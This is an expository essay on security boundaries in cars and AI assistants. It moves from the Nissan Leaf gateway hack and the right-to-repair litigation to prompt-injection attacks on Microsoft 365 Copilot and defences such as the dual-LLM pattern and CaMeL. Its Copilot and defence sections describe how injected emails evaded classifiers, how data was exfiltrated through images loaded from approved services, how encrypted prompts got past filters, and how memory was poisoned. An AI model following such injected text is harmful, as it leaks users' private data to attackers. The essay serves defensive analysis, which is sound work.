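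Diagnostic messages are hard for any filter to handle. Mechanics use them to read stored fault codes, but also to operate parts for a test, unlock protected functions and install firmware. The messages have to reach control units all over the car, so designers exempt them from otherwise strict rules.

The message number is also a poor basis for deciding which messages to allow. In the Leaf, the number identified the control unit, and the contents specified the action. The researchers' commands for the horn, wipers, lights, mirrors and door locks all used the same number. A filter would therefore have to inspect the contents as well as the number to allow a harmless request to that unit while blocking a command to unlock the doors.

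It is unclear why the infotainment side needed the diagnostic range, and Evdokimov and Motspan do not give a reason. It may have been for remote diagnosis over the mobile connection. Workshop equipment normally plugs into a dedicated socket, and the Leaf had a separate network for diagnostics. If no feature depended on the range, Nissan could have closed it on the infotainment side without affecting repairers who use the socket.

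Some BMW cars had the same problem as the Leaf. *0 Days And Mitigations Roadways To Exploit And Secure Connected BMW Cars* reports that logic flaws in BMW's central gateway helped researchers remotely send unauthorised diagnostic requests to in-car systems. Some BMW modules also accepted diagnostic communication while the car was moving above a certain speed.

The Leaf gateway's failure needs a different remedy from the other two. Code signing stops an attacker from replacing a filter, as Keen did in the Tesla, but the Leaf's gateway was still running its original firmware. A search for programming errors might have found the flaw in the interface chip, but the Leaf's gateway was apparently following its rules. Fixing it requires deciding which messages the infotainment system needs to send, blocking the rest, and accepting the loss of any feature that depends on them. An email assistant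 has the same fault if its filter allows every call to the send tool without checking the recipient or the text.

### What the PCAutomotive team could control

The slides list commands for the mirrors, door locks, horn, wipers and lights, and a steering wheel command that went to the driver-assistance controller. SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) adds the windows and reports that the researchers could turn the steering wheel while the car was moving. They could also track the car and record conversations inside it. In the demonstration described in Glon's *Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf’s Steering Remotely* (2025), one researcher worked from a laptop elsewhere and "yanked the steering wheel" while two others rode in the moving car.

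Most of the Jeep's control units ignored diagnostic messages except at low speed. The Leaf's driver-assistance controller acted on at least one while the car was moving, but the slides and these press reports don't include the car's speed or how far the wheel turned. This makes it hard to judge how dangerous the steering command would have been on a fast road.

The researchers could not control the accelerator or brakes, according to newmobility.news' *Hackers gain remote control of 2020 Nissan Leaf, including steering* (2025), and the slides contain no command for either. The gateway may not be the reason, because it let the diagnostic range through to the chassis network too. The brake controller may have rejected such commands, or the researchers may not have found a suitable one. They had learned their commands by buying Nissan's workshop equipment and recording what it sent, so they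 could copy only functions that the equipment offered.

### Nissan, Bosch and the disclosure

PCAutomotive sent its findings to Nissan on 2 August 2023, and the two companies discussed their severity by email until December. In early January 2024 the researchers sent a video of the complete attack, and on 26 January Nissan confirmed the vulnerabilities and began planning its response. Nissan left the researchers to obtain CVE numbers, the identifiers used to catalogue publicly known vulnerabilities.

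This took more than a year. In April 2024 the researchers applied to MITRE, which runs the catalogue, and MITRE referred them to Bosch, the maker of the head unit. In September 2024, thirteen months after the first report, Bosch told them that it had received no information about the vulnerabilities from Nissan. The researchers then sent Bosch their findings directly. Bosch accepted their plan to publish in March 2025 but declined to register the numbers, and referred them to the Automotive Security Research Group. Checkoway and colleagues had found in 2011 that flaws clustered where one company's code met another's. In the Leaf's case, information about the flaws also did not pass from the carmaker to the supplier.

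Nissan told SecurityWeek that it would not disclose specific countermeasures for security reasons. Danila Parnishchev, PCAutomotive's lead researcher, said in May 2025 that his company had received no indication of a patch, newmobility.news reported. NVD published its entry on the interface chip on 15 February 2026. Evdokimov and Motspan also list the gateway's rules as a finding, called "improper traffic filtration", but without a CVE number.

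## Opening the vehicle gateway to repair shops

Nissan could perhaps have blocked diagnostic messages from the Leaf's infotainment system without affecting mechanics, who plug their equipment into a separate socket. Fiat Chrysler, now part of Stellantis, restricted what tools could do through the diagnostic socket, so its gateway hindered independent mechanics doing work that car owners had requested. Carmakers and repairers have since fought over access in American and European courts.

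### What the gateway blocks

FCA US, Fiat Chrysler's American company, has put a secure gateway into most of its cars since the 2018 model year, according to its *Security Gateway Module FAQ* (2024). The first of these cars came out about two years after the Jeep recall, but the FAQ attributes the gateway to government cybersecurity guidance and does not mention the recall.

A tool that the company has not approved can still read data from the car, but it cannot change much. According to *TEXA updates to AutoAuth certification for FCA Secure Gateway Access*, a report in the trade magazine FenderBender, the gateway blocks calibrations, commands that operate a component for a test, and "relearns", in which a control unit adjusts itself to a new part. It even stops an unregistered tool from clearing a fault code.

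Ordinary repairs depend on these functions. *Closing Shop* (Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly, 2026) gives the examples of releasing an electronic parking brake and pairing a new part with the car. A garage may also have to recalibrate a driver-assistance camera after replacing a windscreen, or program a replacement control unit.

The functions that repair shops need are also useful to attackers, as the Jeep's brake-bleeding command showed. A filter that checks only the command cannot distinguish a repair from an attack, so it also needs information about the sender.

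### Registering a tool

FCA US responded with a registration system called AutoAuth. A diagnostic tool maker signs a legal agreement and connects to a server that FCA US's *AutoAuth High Level Overview* (2024) calls an authentication bridge, which keeps outside companies away from the carmaker's internal systems. The repair shop registers once, and its tool can then unlock the gateway in any number of cars. The fee is $50 a year for up to five employees and $2 for each additional one.

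This lets the gateway require proof that the tool belongs to a registered user, a check that basic CAN lacks. However, the check doesn't seem to limit what the user does next. FCA US says an unlocked tool has the same capabilities as it would on a car without a gateway. A mechanic who only wants to clear a fault code therefore gets far more access than the job requires. In 2011, Checkoway and colleagues attacked a car through a mechanic's diagnostic device. An attacker who took over a registered user's device today might well get through the gateway with it.

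Repairers object mainly to depending on the carmaker, which competes with them through its dealers. In a survey by Wiens and colleagues, 88% of mechanics had turned away a repair in the previous year because they lacked the software tools. That figure covers every kind of manufacturer software, so it does not show how much work the gateways alone prevent. Wiens and colleagues campaign for the right to repair, and their recommendations include an end to secure gateways for regular repairs.

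### The Massachusetts data access law

A 2013 Massachusetts law gave independent repairers the same diagnostic information as dealers. In November 2020, nearly three-quarters of voters approved a stronger law, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2023). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Plaintiff's Pre-Argument Brief* (2021), which presents the carmakers' side, quotes the 2020 law's two main requirements.

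The first covers the on-board diagnostic systems of cars from the 2018 model year onwards. Carmakers must standardise access and stop requiring their own authorisation, or use an authorisation system that is the same for all makes and run by an unaffiliated body. AutoAuth seems to satisfy neither option, because the carmakers said in their own brief that Fiat Chrysler kept control of user authentication.

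The second requirement covers telematics, the mobile connection through which a car sends data to its manufacturer. From the 2022 model year, cars with telematics must have an open platform that owners can reach through a phone app. An owner can let a repairer use the platform during a job to read data and, if the repair requires it, send commands to components.

The Alliance sued within weeks of the vote. It argued that the unaffiliated body did not exist, so carmakers could comply only by removing their authorisation checks. Anyone with access to a car and enough technical skill could then write harmful data to it. A General Motors witness warned that this could include changing the software that controls the brakes. The brief also quotes federal officials who worried that a standardised system would let one successful attack reach many more vehicles.

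The carmakers had good grounds for objecting to the timetable. Every expert at the 2021 trial agreed that the companies could not provide the platform immediately, and a witness for the law's backers accepted that the unaffiliated body did not exist. The argument about standardisation is less convincing as a defence of existing designs, because the flaws behind the Jeep recall had already affected a great many vehicles at once.

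### Two letters from the road safety regulator

In May 2023 a judge refused to block the law, and the Massachusetts attorney general began enforcing it on 1 June. On 13 June NHTSA told 22 carmakers in a letter that federal vehicle safety law overrode the state law. According to Mondaq, the agency said it expected them to comply fully with their federal obligations.

The Auto Care Association, which represents independent repairers and parts companies, replied that NHTSA had misread the law, which in its view did not require carmakers to leave data unencrypted or let just anyone send commands to a car. The text partly supports this, because it calls for secure communication and the owner's permission. It also allows an authorisation system, as long as carmakers do not run it. Repairers could therefore accept a check on who was using a tool but object to carmakers controlling that check.

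On 22 August NHTSA narrowed its objection. In a letter to the state's lawyers, NHTSA (2023) described the danger as remote access to safety-critical systems "at scale", and said that a carefully built short-range connection, such as Bluetooth, would not conflict with federal law. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) confirmed that this was one way to comply. NHTSA accepted that carmakers would need time to build it. It also warned them not to switch off telematics to avoid the law, because telematics can send the location of a crash to emergency services.

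Short-range radio limits how many cars an attacker can reach at once, as Sprint's block did for the Jeep, but it is not secure in itself. The attack on the Leaf began over Bluetooth, so the receiving software would still need to check who was connecting and what they asked for.

The Auto Care Association (2023) rejected the Bluetooth solution because it would not put repairers on equal terms with carmakers. In a December letter published by the Office of Representative Auchincloss (2023), members of Congress pointed out that NHTSA let carmakers keep the remote access it considered risky for repair shops. NHTSA had itself written that no kind of repairer, including carmakers and their dealers, necessarily posed a greater cybersecurity concern than another. Each organisation that can send remote commands gives attackers another target, which is a reason to limit their number. But the carmaker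 is also a target, so this doesn't explain why it should be the one to keep the access.

### The court rulings

Federal judge Denise Casper dismissed the carmakers' remaining claims on 11 February 2025. According to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025), she found that the Alliance lacked standing to sue and had not proved that the law obstructed the purposes of federal law. Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* (2025) reports that her decision relied on a limited reading of what the law covers. She did not need to decide which technical design would be safe.

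The Alliance said the ruling would introduce security risks and appealed in March (WBUR, 2025). When the appeals court heard the case on 3 February 2026, at least one judge said she was "troubled" by aspects of the law, according to *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026). The judges urged both sides to seek a technical solution through mediation. The attorney general declined, partly because she had no power to amend the statute.

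The court had still not ruled when *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026) reviewed the case on 24 August 2026. The Alliance is also challenging a similar law that Maine voters passed in 2023, and Maine has given carmakers until September 2027 to provide their platforms. In May 2026, a U.S. House committee removed wireless access from a national repair bill but kept access to the diagnostic information that dealers receive.

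### UN Regulation 155 and the European gateway case

The European Union has applied UN Regulation 155, a general cybersecurity rule, to all new cars since July 2024. It requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and the years after production. The carmaker must assess and reduce risks, including those from suppliers. It must also watch for new attacks and vulnerabilities, respond to them, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The related standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers can organise this work.

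Neither document prescribes a gateway or a particular division of the car's networks. Regulation 155 lists bypassing network separation among the threats that a carmaker should consider, but the carmaker chooses the protection and has to justify it. A gateway can be a good way to meet the requirement.

Fiat Chrysler's Italian company relied on Regulation 155 when two repair chains, A.T.U and Carglass, challenged its gateway. The company required mechanics to register, log in to its server personally and pay for a subscription. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the company argued that cybersecurity made these conditions necessary.

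The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in October 2023. EU law already gave repairers a right of access, and the court held that carmakers could not add conditions that the law did not list, because they could then make access impossible in practice. *ECJ decision* (2023), by the repair chains' lawyers, Osborne Clarke, adds that carmakers had to secure their cars through technical design instead. Regulation 155 did not justify the conditions because it does not affect laws on authorised access. A court in Cologne then prohibited Stellantis from imposing the conditions.

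This left carmakers, who had a duty to protect their cars, with little freedom to check who was changing them through the diagnostic socket. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) acknowledges that the law prevented effective measures. The new rules, in force since June 2026, let carmakers impose stricter conditions where the possible consequences are greater.

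| What the repairer does | What the carmaker may require |
|---|---|
| Reads fault codes or the car's identification number | No authentication |
| Operates a part for a test, calibrates a sensor or clears certain fault codes | Proof of the tool's and the business's identity, and a log of each action |
| Reprograms a control unit | The same, usually with proof of the employee's identity, plus a continuous online connection and a record of the car's state before and after |

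The tool's manufacturer or an independent certification body checks the repairer's identity, and the carmaker normally receives only a pseudonym. The carmaker issues the credentials, but it can refuse them only for reasons specified in the rules. Credentials for making changes to a car may expire after 24 hours. A carmaker may limit tools to reading data while the car is moving, if it places the same limit on its own dealers. The Leaf had no such limit on at least one steering command.

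This is much closer to least privilege than a gateway that opens fully to any registered tool. It is too early to know how well this works. Some of the carmakers' duties to supply reprogramming software to independent toolmakers do not start until 2028.

### Bypass modules

Some owners do not use the official route. A retail listing, Modern Muscle Xtreme's *Security Gateway Bypass Module by Z-Automotive*, offers hardware that bypasses the Fiat Chrysler gateway for $69, not much more than a year's registration. The listing mentions tuning tools, so the customers are not all repairers whom the registration system has failed. It gives no sales figures, and the number of cars with such a module is unknown.

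A repair shop that uses a registered tool leaves the gateway in place, where it can still block unregistered tools. An owner who fits a bypass loses that protection against everyone, including people who have nothing to do with repairs. A carmaker deciding whether a gateway is worth having should therefore consider how many owners will bypass it as well as how many attacks it will stop.

The email assistant's developer faces a similar choice. If the assistant cannot send anything after reading a stranger's message, some users will ask for an exception, and others will connect a mail tool without that restriction. An exception that lets the user approve one reply to one address would still limit what the assistant can send, although users who approve too readily can weaken that protection.

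## Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that read and acted in one context

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers office workers' questions from their organisation's documents. In 2025 it gave a single model both the user's private data and emails from strangers, and Microsoft relied on filters around the model to keep the two apart. In January that year, Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found a way past all of these filters and named it EchoLeak.

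### Emails and internal documents in one context

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It puts the passages that seem most relevant into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about material outside its training data.

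Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack on behalf of the team that found it. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone could send an employee an email, and Copilot searched those emails too. If the employee later asked a question to which a hostile email seemed relevant, the model received the question, the internal documents and the stranger's text in one sequence. The researchers wrote an email that seemed relevant to many common questions, so that Copilot was more likely to retrieve it.

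The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Ravia writes that earlier attacks on widely used assistants had required the user to direct the assistant to a malicious source, or could extract only a very limited range of data.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public sources, points out that Copilot could not send email by itself and could only write an answer on the employee's screen. But the chat window could display images, and the request that loads an image can carry data out. Writing an answer was therefore a privileged action, even though it didn't involve a tool for sending data.

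Copilot had all three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta. It had access to private data because it could search the employee's messages and files. It was exposed to untrusted content because those messages included emails from outsiders. It could communicate externally because the employee's browser would load images from addresses in its answers.

### The safeguards and why they failed

Microsoft used a classifier, a model trained to recognise injected instructions, to stop them from reaching Copilot's language model. The researchers got past it by writing their email as if its instructions were for the employee. Ordinary office email often contains instructions for its reader, so a classifier strict enough to block this email would probably block many harmless ones. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real attacks to train such a classifier on.

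A second filter removed external links from Copilot's answers before the employee saw them, but it did not recognise some notations that the chat window turned into links or images. The Tesla gateway had a similar gap in 2017, when two parts of its software interpreted file names differently.

The browser still had to load the image, and it could load images only from sites approved by the page's content security policy. The attacker's server was not approved, but many Microsoft services were. One of them, part of Teams, would fetch content from another address on request, so it could pass the data to the attacker's server. The browser checked only the first destination against the policy, much as the Leaf's gateway checked a message's number but not its contents. The Teams service was also a confused deputy, because it used its approved status to make a request for the attacker.

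Copilot normally tells the user which documents it used, which might have revealed the email, but the researchers could make the model leave it out. This safeguard was unreliable because it depended on the same model the attacker had taken over.

The link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary software with fixed rules, and they were the only safeguards that could still stop the data from leaving once the model was following the attacker's instructions. Microsoft could correct mistakes in either once it knew about them. The classifier is harder to correct because there is no clear difference between the email it should have blocked and one a colleague might send.

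Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to a low-privilege program using a more privileged one to reach protected files, which is Hardy's confused deputy. He hopes that a more specific name will lead to more specific protection, as the term "stack overflow" did for one kind of memory error. His company developed a product to detect scope violations, so it had a commercial interest in this argument. Such a detector may well catch more attacks, but it still has to infer what a piece of text is meant to do.

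### What Microsoft fixed

Microsoft had begun fixing the flaw by April 2025 and finished in May. The fix was made on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. On 11 June it published an advisory under the number CVE-2025-32711. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and described it as "AI command injection in M365 Copilot". INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

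Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to Ravia. In another vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the US agency CISA lists no exploitation but says that an attacker could automate the attack.

The GCVE record classifies EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements, a family of faults that includes SQL injection. This category fits the link filter, which missed certain notations, but it fits the email less well because ordinary sentences contain no special elements to neutralise.

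The public descriptions of the fix are incomplete. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from incoming external content and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Removing those links and images closes a route that the attack used, but the model can still receive a stranger's email and an internal document together.

Reddy and Gujral go further and propose that Copilot answer from internal sources only, unless the user explicitly asks it to include external ones. They write that EchoLeak would then fail by design, although their own table of defences lists this measure as insufficient against data theft that requires no click. They ran no experiments that could settle the matter. The measure would also make Copilot less useful, because many office questions need both kinds of source. For example, to tell an employee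 whether a supplier's offer fits the project budget, Copilot has to read the supplier's email and an internal spreadsheet.

### Later findings in Copilot

Researchers reported at least four more sets of flaws in Microsoft's assistants in 2026. The set disclosed in Microsoft 365 Copilot in August let attackers cross a boundary that EchoLeak had not needed to cross. The set disclosed in December again let attackers use an unopened email to extract data.

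| Finding | Product | How the attacker's text arrived | How data could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email, with no click | An image loaded through a Teams service |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | A link that the user clicked | An image loaded through Bing |
| Rubrik's sandbox escape, August 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A malicious document uploaded to Copilot | Access to files through the servers behind the sandbox |
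| CoSnitch, August 2026 | Copilot Personal | A link that the user clicked, or a web page that the user asked Copilot to summarise | Copilot's own web requests |
| ReLeak, December 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email, with no click | An image, a link to a saved file, or code |

The August finding came from Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of data security company Rubrik. Its head, Joe Hladik, described it in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *AI sandbox escape exposes gaps in enterprise assistant security* (2026). A sandbox is an environment meant to isolate whatever runs inside it from other systems. Hladik said his team broke out of Copilot's sandbox and reached the underlying infrastructure in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, potentially exposing a customer's SharePoint and OneDrive files. Microsoft has patched the flaw, but Hladik's team thinks the technique could work on other assistants.

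EchoLeak did not need to escape a sandbox, because Copilot itself had retrieved the internal documents and given them to the model. A stronger sandbox therefore would not have stopped EchoLeak, and better link filtering would not have repaired the sandbox. In the interview, which Rubrik sponsored, Hladik did not explain how the sandbox attack began. According to press coverage of Rubrik's work, it could start with a malicious document that someone uploaded to Copilot for review. An outsider could therefore have started it by emailing the document to an employee. In both attacks an outsider's material reached the model, but in this one someone had to give it to Copilot.

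Another August finding, CoSnitch, is easy to confuse with this one. Varonis, the security company that found it, reports in *CoSnitch* (2026) that it affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product. The United Nations University also states that it did not affect the enterprise version. However, SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) mentions an attack that week on Microsoft 365 Copilot, apparently meaning CoSnitch.

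In CoSnitch, a prepared link made Copilot carry out the attacker's request as soon as the page opened. Copilot could read data from connected accounts, such as Gmail, and send it out by fetching a web address. The attacker's text arrived where the user's request normally goes, so training a model to distrust retrieved documents would not have helped much.

Varonis also found that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions stayed there until the user deleted them, even after a password change. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released its patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the flaws.

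An attacker who alters the memory can do harm without taking any data out, so the lethal trifecta doesn't cover this case. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, is meant to cover it. Willison (2025) explains in *Prompt injection* that the rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three abilities in a session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing anything or communicating outward. Willison likes the rule but objects that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can still do damage without private data. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that the rule counts any system that matters to the user's security as sensitive.

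SearchLeak, which Varonis had disclosed in June, was closer to EchoLeak, although it needed one click. According to TechRadar, the browser briefly displayed the attacker's content before Microsoft's software finished removing the unsafe parts. The image request then went through Bing, which the content security policy allowed and which would fetch other addresses on request. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical. Fixing the Teams route had not removed the general problem that an approved service may contact an unapproved site.

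The team behind EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more attacks on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Each began with an email that Copilot retrieved when the user made a normal request, even if the user had not opened it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had documented a block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, but that the block failed. Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers complaining that "too little progress has been made".

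### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Microsoft could respond by building a better classifier or by using a model trained to ignore instructions in emails. Either defence would let Copilot keep combining internal and external sources, and users would lose no features. A developer can also add a classifier without changing the model behind it. If either defence worked almost perfectly, the weaknesses in link filters and site lists would matter much less.

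Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences of this general kind. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Most developers of these defences had tested them against a fixed set of known attacks, or against automated attacks not designed for the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which respond to the defence. An automated attacker proposes a text, receives a score for how well it worked, and uses the score to produce better candidates over many rounds. The researchers ran versions of this loop based on reinforcement learning, on a search in which a language model rewrites promising texts, and on gradients calculated from the target model's internals.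 They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

| Approach | Defences tested | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or markers in the model's input | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% against each |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% against PIGuard, above 90% against the others |
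| A hidden test that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80% against Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% against MELON |

MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attackers succeeded 2% of the time in fixed tests on a standard set of agent tasks. With the adaptive search, attackers succeeded 96% of the time on the same kind of tasks. Because the researchers followed each defence's original test procedure, the figures don't show which defence is best.

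On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The filter models failed for much the same reason as Microsoft's classifier. Many successful attacks looked like routine office notes and did not openly tell the model to ignore its user. A filter could catch more of them only by blocking many more harmless texts. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem, although Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

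A filter can also miss text that the model can decode. SC Media describes an attack on xAI's assistant Grok by Rony Utevsky of the security company Adversa. He put encrypted instructions and the key to decrypt them on the same web page. A filter that scanned the page detected only scrambled text, but Grok decrypted it and followed the instructions. Grok was still leaking data in August 2026, although Adversa had reported the flaw in June.

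### How far better models help

The conditions in these experiments favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed a large computing budget, and in attacks on filters they gave the search each filter's confidence score. An outsider who emails a company would not see that score. However, attackers can often practise on their own copy of a commercial product, and the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of how MELON worked. Security researchers normally assume a capable attacker because defenders can't choose who attacks them.

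One could also fairly object that the defences were mostly research projects, some built on fairly small models, and that newer commercial models are better trained. The success rates of 11% and 25% in the automated tests that Ye and colleagues cite are far lower than most of those in the table. The attacks and tasks were different, so the gap does not measure how much models improved, but better training probably explains some of it.

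Nasr and colleagues suggest that training might improve further if developers generated new attacks against the model throughout the process. In image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks gave little lasting protection. Generating new ones throughout training gave meaningful resistance, but only against the kinds of attack used. Someone attacking an office assistant by email has far more freedom than those kinds of attack allowed, because they could put the instructions in a message on almost any subject, in almost any wording or language.

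If a future model resisted 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent 100 different emails would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a model that resists one email may resist every similar one. But attackers can change their approach after a failure and send the same email to thousands of organisations. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral.

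OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. The company's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added systems to detect attacks. In the same post, which Willison quotes, Stuckey called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem". Atlas therefore also has a mode in which the agent works without the user's login details. An attacker who takes over the agent in this mode can't use it to read the user's email, because the agent isn't signed in to the account.

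## The two-model design: one model plans, another reads

An email assistant can't use a logged-out mode like the one in Atlas, because it needs the user's mailbox. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A model with no tools reads strangers' text, and a second model uses the tools without ever receiving that text. He had considered asking the user to approve every action, but expected people to get into the habit of clicking "OK".

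### Planner, reader and controller

The planner, which Willison calls the privileged LLM, takes the user's request and decides which tools to call. The reader, which he calls the quarantined LLM, handles any text that a stranger could have written. Willison assumes that the reader could "go rogue at any moment".

An ordinary program, the controller, connects the two models. It carries out the planner's tool calls, stores each result under a name such as VAR1, and gives the planner only the name. The planner can use that name in later instructions without receiving the text. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the latest email, which is from the supplier.

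| Step | What the planner receives | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of the latest email. | The request | Nothing |
| The planner calls the tool that fetches the email. The controller stores the text as VAR1. | The name VAR1 | Nothing |
| The planner asks the reader to summarise VAR1. The controller inserts the real text into this instruction. | Nothing new | The instruction and the full email |
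| The reader writes a summary. The controller stores it as VAR2. | The name VAR2 and a notice that the summary is ready | Nothing new |
| The planner writes an answer containing the name VAR2. The controller inserts the summary and shows the answer to the user. | Nothing new | Nothing new |

If the supplier's email contains a prompt injection, the attacker may control the summary. But the reader can't call a tool, and the planner never receives the summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes several agent designs mathematically and concludes that an injection can't add a tool call in the two-model design. Unlike the Jeep's main processor, which could reprogram the chip that restricted it, the reader can only return text for the controller to store.

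Willison allows one exception. If the reader only has to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer exactly matches one of them before passing it to the planner.

The user still reads the summary, so an attacker could use the summary to persuade them to paste private data into a website. The controller also has to block links and images that could carry data out, as those in EchoLeak did. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. One programming mistake that passes a stranger's text to the planner would undo the protection.

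### The wrong address for Bob

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw that Willison had missed. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes their example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planner can write a sensible plan without reading the notes:

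1. Find the notes of the last meeting.
2. Have the reader extract the document's name and Bob's address.
3. Fetch the document.
4. Send it to the address.

Suppose an attacker wrote part of the notes. They can't add a step that deletes the user's files, but they can make the reader return an address they control instead of Bob's. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

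This might not require a prompt injection. If the notes gave a false address for Bob, a human assistant could make the same mistake. A reading model that ignored every instruction in the notes would still extract the false address.

The example depends on the difference between control flow and data flow. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) defines both for these agents. Control flow is which steps run, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is how values pass between steps, including the values that decide which branch of a plan to take. In the two-model design, the planner fixes the steps without reading untrusted text, which protects control flow. Data flow remains unprotected because the reader supplies some of the values.

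A permission check on the send tool therefore does little for safety unless it also covers the recipient and the text. The Leaf's gateway had a similar weakness because it filtered messages only by number.

An injection can leak private data even when the recipient is correct. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the plan sends a reply drafted by the reader, and an injection makes the reader quote private notes in the draft. The plan again runs as written and sends the notes in the reply.

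### How CaMeL tracks the address

Google DeepMind responded with CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Its planner writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, a programming language that models write well. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and replaces the controller.

Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The program has three instructions:

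1. Fetch the latest email.
2. Have the reader extract Bob's address from it.
3. Send a reminder, with a subject and text that the planner has already written, to that address.

The interpreter accepts the reader's answer only if it has the form of an email address. This check keeps out other text but can't show whose address it is, so the interpreter also records that the address came from an email, which a stranger could have written. Before running the third instruction, the interpreter applies a rule about recipients. It sends the reminder if the user's settings already mark the address as trusted, and otherwise it can ask the user to approve it.

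The record attached to each value, called a data label, lists the value's sources and the people who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). In the example of Bob's document, an attacker can still change the address in the notes, but the changed address carries a label showing that it came from the notes. The interpreter can use that label to stop the email without recognising an attack or understanding the notes. Microsoft's classifier for Copilot, by contrast, had to judge whether an email was hostile from its wording.

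However, the interpreter treats honest notes the same way, so the user must approve Bob's address too if it is genuine but new to the system. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence he has seen, but he worries about the rules because he still finds them hard to get right after two decades in application security.

Labels can also disappear when one agent delegates work to another. If the first agent writes a value from a tool into its instructions for the second, the second agent's planner receives untrusted text as part of its task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) proposes an interpreter that passes instructions and values separately, so the values keep their labels.

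*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in CaMeL's tracking even within a single agent. A program can reveal a secret through the branch it doesn't take, and CaMeL may not label the result as secret. The ordinary software around the interpreter also retries failed plans and has no tracking, so repeated attempts can leak information about what the interpreter blocked. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that it catches every forbidden flow. Garby and colleagues built an agent on a small programming language that does have such a proof, checked by computer. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in simulated banking tasks.

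### What a fixed plan costs

A planner that can't read results can't change its plan in response to them, but it can prepare for some possibilities in advance. If the user wants to accept the supplier's new delivery date only if it falls before the end of the month, the program can have the reader extract the date and then take one of two branches. But if the supplier replies with an unexpected question, the program has no branch for it. And if the user asks the assistant to do whatever the supplier's message requests, the planner can plan almost nothing, because it can't read the request.

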